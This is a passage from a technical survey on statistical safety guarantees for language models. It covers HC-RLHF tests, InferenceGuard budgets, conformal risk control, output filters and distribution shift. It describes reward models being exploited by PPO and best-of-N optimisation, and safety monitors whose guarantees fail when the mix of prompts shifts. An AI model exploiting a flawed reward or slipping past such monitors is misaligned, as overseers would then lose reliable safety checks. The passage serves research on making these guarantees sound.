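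Under the theorem, the probability of returning a model that violates the constraint is at most δ. This assumes that the test average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable with thousands of prompts, and that future prompts resemble the reserved ones. The learned cost model determines what counts as harm. The printed algorithm compares the costs with zero even when the developer has set a stricter limit. With a limit of −4, a model with an average cost of −2 could pass, so the developer needs to subtract the limit from the costs first.

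δ limits how often an unsafe model passes, which is different from how often a passing model is unsafe. If a developer trains 100 models and 90 are slightly over the limit, up to nine of those may pass on average, alongside at most ten safe ones. Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. With a fresh test for each of ten unsafe models, the chance that at least one passes can reach 65%. Testing each at δ/10 keeps it below 10%. The certificate also covers only one fixed set of weights, so a retrained model needs a new test.

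In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ at 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%. More importantly, every candidate was safe and passed the test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model. On a three-billion-parameter model, with one training run per cost limit, HC-RLHF met all five limits, from 0 to −12, while *Safe RLHF* missed the two strictest.

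The guarantee comes from fresh data and a valid statistical bound, regardless of how many parameters were fitted. Suppose people label answers to 4,000 new prompts and find at most 8.3% unsafe. For any fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality then gives 90% confidence that the true unsafe rate is at most 10%. The inequality makes no assumption about the distribution of a bounded loss. Fitting a single threshold makes another attempt easier, because the developer can compute the loss at every threshold from the same saved answers. A threshold between two models also has a safe fallback, since it can send every prompt to the guardian. When a model fails HC-RLHF's test, the developer has to train another or go back to an earlier one.

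### A limit for every response

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, try to limit the cost of each response instead of the average. Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the weights unchanged and gives each response a safety budget *d*. A cost function charges for each token, and the program tracks the remaining budget:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d.$$

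Here cₜ is the cost of the latest token and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the budget runs out, the response's task cost becomes infinite. A policy with any positive probability of exhausting the budget therefore has an infinite expected cost, so a policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability one.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The cost function can judge unfinished text and never gives a negative cost. The experiments used *Safe RLHF*'s cost model, which gives harmless answers negative scores, so the implementation would have to cut these off at zero.
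- An optimal policy exists and has a finite cost, which means that there is some way to answer the prompt within the budget.
- The task cost is bounded for any finite penalty, and both it and the transitions between the model's internal states satisfy continuity conditions.
- The program actually finds the optimal policy.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. In practice, InferenceGuard replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one, samples several continuations and keeps the best. A small network can predict which unfinished responses will stay within budget. If 95% of the base model's continuations for a prompt exceed the budget, there is a 19% chance that all 32 independent samples will exceed it.

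Every test response stayed within budget on the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3, and 91.04% did on Alpaca-7B. The other 9% or so exceeded a limit that the theorem's ideal policy would never exceed. These rates reflect only harm that the cost model detects. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) to future work.

### Reward models that optimisation exploits

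A learned score can satisfy a constraint while the quality it is meant to measure declines. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested this using prompts from a different dataset than the one used to train the reward models. They optimised a two-billion-parameter language model with PPO and separately used best-of-N with up to 405 samples. A larger "gold" reward model, trained on data from the same source as the new prompts, scored the results.

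Two reward models designed to resist exploitation failed under different optimisation methods. With GRM, gold scores rose during PPO but fell under best-of-N as the number of samples grew. With ODIN, which scores quality and length separately, gold scores fell during PPO but rose modestly under best-of-N. A reward model that resists exploitation under one method may therefore fail under another.

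The proposed repair, SMORM, trains one network on ordinary preference pairs and on scores for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. A response then has to do well on several attributes to score highly. SMORM clearly outperformed the alternatives under both kinds of optimisation, though the judge was a learned model. An accompanying theorem shows that a response's average attribute score is at least *c* times its overall score, minus a constant, but its assumptions allow *c* to be zero, and then a high overall score guarantees nothing about the attributes.

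Calibrating a threshold on human labels protects it from a bad reward model only while the rest of the system stays the same. Best-of-N is more likely to pick an output that the reward model overrates as the number of samples grows, so a threshold fitted with 16 samples could meet its budget and then far exceed it after an operator raised the number to 1,000.

### Losses that rise and fall

The conformal rule requires that a more cautious threshold never increase the loss, but with some important losses it can. Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets one wrong. If a stricter threshold makes it decline five of the questions it had answered correctly, the error rate among the remaining answers rises from 10% to 20%. The same problem can arise with a preference vector, since putting more weight on harmlessness doesn't always make the measured answers more harmless.

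Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse an extreme case. A program chooses among *m* risky settings, each of which fails with probability *p* independently of the others, and one setting that never fails. If *q* is the chance that a risky setting looks acceptable on the calibration set, the standard rule has an expected loss of

$$p\,\big[1-(1-q)^m\big].$$

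If each risky setting has an expected loss *p* of 0.2, the budget is 0.10 and there are 100 calibration examples, the chance *q* that a given risky setting looks safe is about 0.23%. The expected loss is 0.04 with 100 risky settings but 0.18 with 1,000, because at least one of them will probably look safe by luck. With 400 examples, the expected loss stays below 0.001 even with 1,000 settings. For a fixed number of examples, the loss approaches *p* as the number of settings grows, and *p* can be close to 1. Angelopoulos (2026) warns in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the standard rule can fail "arbitrarily badly".

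For losses between 0 and 1, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the expected loss exceeds the budget by at most

$$D(m,n)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m)}{2n}}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\log(2m)}}.$$

This assumes that the examples are independent and that the last setting's true average loss is within the budget. Their fix is to subtract D from the budget before fitting, which also requires the last setting to meet the reduced budget. The table shows the effect on a 10% budget with 100 settings, when every loss is 0 or 1.

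| Calibration examples | Largest possible excess | Failures the standard rule allows | Failures the repaired rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.089 | 39 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 99 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 999 | 820 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 9,999 | 9,435 |

A tighter proof could not remove the correction, because a matching lower bound shows that the standard rule can exceed its budget by an amount of order √(log *m*/*n*). A different selection rule might do better.

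Angelopoulos's repair measures stability instead, meaning how much the average loss changes when the program fits the threshold without the example it will be judged on. For the error rate among answered questions, he bounds this change by

$$\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1},$$

where K is the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one example is removed. With 400 examples, a budget of 0.10 and an average K of 5, the bound is 0.022. The printed result adds this amount directly to the error rate among answered questions. The algebra requires dividing it by the share of questions answered, so a system that answers half of them could exceed its budget by 0.045. The developer also has to bound K or estimate it from data.

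Another approach is to force the fitted curve to fall. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, accept a threshold only if every stricter one also meets the target on the calibration data. With a 15% target, they measured average error rates of 14.3% on conversational questions and 13.8% on medical ones, while answering 46.2% and 58.7% of the questions. The guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set. The rule as printed also can't work if the list of thresholds includes one that rejects everything, and with a 15% target the strictest threshold has to accept at least six calibration answers.

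*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to complete responses. The method samples only from responses whose scores pass a threshold. Because a stricter threshold can remove a correct response while leaving wrong ones, the method replaces the loss with an upper bound that never rises as the threshold tightens. It also adds a small probability of abstaining so that a safe option always exists. The resulting guarantee holds on average over calibration data, prompts and sampled responses.

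The abstention probability can't be too small. In the idealised version of the rule, the correction for the unseen prompt is 1/(*p*(*n* + 1)), where *p* is the abstention probability and *n* is the number of examples. With 400 examples and a 1% abstention probability, the correction is about 0.25, more than twice a 10% budget. Raising the probability to 5% lowers the correction to about 0.05.

### Several limits at once

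An operator may want to limit several harms at once, such as toxicity, false medical claims and privacy violations. If each of five limits holds with 95% probability, all five hold together with at least 75% probability. Testing each limit at 99% raises that minimum to 95%.

Limits on several expected losses are easy to combine when one threshold controls all the losses and raising it lowers each one. The operator can fit a threshold for each loss and use the highest, which keeps every expected loss within its limit without extra data.

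Conflicting limits are harder to meet because a threshold that reduces harm may increase needless refusals. In Conformal Arbitrage's safety experiment, no reported setting kept excess severity below 0.3 while choosing the more helpful response at least 40% of the time. More calibration data would not make those requirements compatible. For training, the convergence theorem from Li and colleagues also assumes that some model can meet all the constraints.

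Separate thresholds offer more flexibility but need more data. Three thresholds with 100 possible values each give a million combinations. Under the bound from Aldirawi and colleagues, each loss could then exceed its limit by up to 0.028 with 10,000 examples, compared with 0.018 for a single threshold. With 400 examples, the possible excess is 0.139, which is larger than a 10% limit itself. One combination must also meet every limit so that it can serve as a fallback, but refusing everything meets only a limit on harm, not one on refusals.

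Angelopoulos's stability theorem also covers several parameters, and he applies it to reducing bias in predictions of reoffending across overlapping race and sex groups. A developer would still need to bound the stability of the fitting procedure they use.

### How much an output filter can certify

A filter that withholds unreliable answers may have to withhold a large share of them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the minimum. Let μ be the model's average loss before filtering, α the limit for released answers, and M the largest possible loss. If the system releases a share *p* of its answers, then

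$$\mu\le \alpha p+M(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-p\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}.$$

Before *Safe RLHF*'s training, 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers were harmful. Even a filter that recognised harm perfectly would have had to withhold at least 48% of all answers to bring the harmful share of those released down to 10%. After training, the rate was 2.45%, already below that limit without a filter. Retraining can therefore reduce how many answers a filter has to withhold, which is a strong reason to combine the two.

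Even when the model is good enough, a high-probability certificate needs a safety margin. With 400 labelled answers and 90% confidence, the version of Hoeffding's bound that Kotte uses adds 0.061 to the measured error rate. It therefore certifies a 10% limit only if at most 15 answers are wrong, while the conformal rule for average loss allows 39. The empirical Bernstein bound accounts for variance and is tighter when errors are rare. If eight of the 400 answers are wrong, Hoeffding's bound certifies a limit of 8.1% and Bernstein's 5.5%. Certifying a 1% limit with no observed errors takes about 15,000 labelled answers with Hoeffding's bound and about 700 with Bernstein's.

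Kotte tested these bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. The six models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the targets allowed error rates from 5% to 20%. The Hoeffding bound certified 51 combinations, the Bernstein bound 72, and a method based on betting 80, or 11% of the total. The betting method multiplies an imaginary stake after each answer, raising it when the loss is below the target, and certifies a threshold once the stake has grown tenfold. In the main run, no certified combination exceeded its target on the test data.

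Most of the failures are unsurprising given the models' error rates. On factual questions, the average error rate was 62%, so meeting a 10% target required withholding at least 58% of the answers. Even with a 40% target, only 13% of the question-answering combinations could be certified. The experiments covered factual questions, classification and extracting structured information, but not harmlessness. A safety-trained model with a much lower failure rate should be easier to certify.

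Kotte recommends measuring the base error rate before calibrating, to see whether the target is realistic. The developer then chooses a bound and a confidence score, and rechecks the error rate whenever the prompts change.

### Prompts unlike the calibration set

A change in the mix of prompts can break a guarantee even if the model and threshold stay the same. Suppose a system answers unsafely on 2% of ordinary prompts and 60% of adversarial ones. If 10% of the calibration prompts are adversarial, the overall rate is 7.8%, within a 10% budget. If their share rises to 30%, the rate becomes 19.4%.

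Aldirawi and colleagues extend their analysis to changes in the mix of prompts by giving more weight to calibration examples that are more common among the new prompts. The developer has to know or estimate how the mix has changed, and weighting can't account for an attack that is absent from the calibration set.

In 16 transfers, Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. Fixed thresholds missed the 10% error target in 14 of them. So did adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each answer, at all seven step sizes tested. Base error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%, so a system that met the target would have had to withhold at least a third of its answers.

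The adaptive method did better under gradual change, where it reduced violations from 15 of 25 cases to one. But its update formula, as printed, lowers the threshold after a bad answer, even though a lower threshold releases more answers. If the code used the same sign, these experiments would be weak evidence for or against adaptive methods.

A monitor that was given the correct result for every prompt, including those it declined, had no violations in the 16 transfers. On easier data it released 65% to 97% of the answers, so it did not succeed just by withholding everything. Kotte proves that if prompts can change arbitrarily, a system that observes losses only on the answers it releases cannot guarantee the limit at all times unless it never releases an answer.

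An operator who learns about harm only from users' complaints has even less information than that. Having people label every withheld answer would supply the missing feedback, but they would then be reviewing the prompts that the filter was meant to handle automatically. Labelling a random sample of the withheld answers would take less work, but the monitor's guarantee assumes feedback on all of them.
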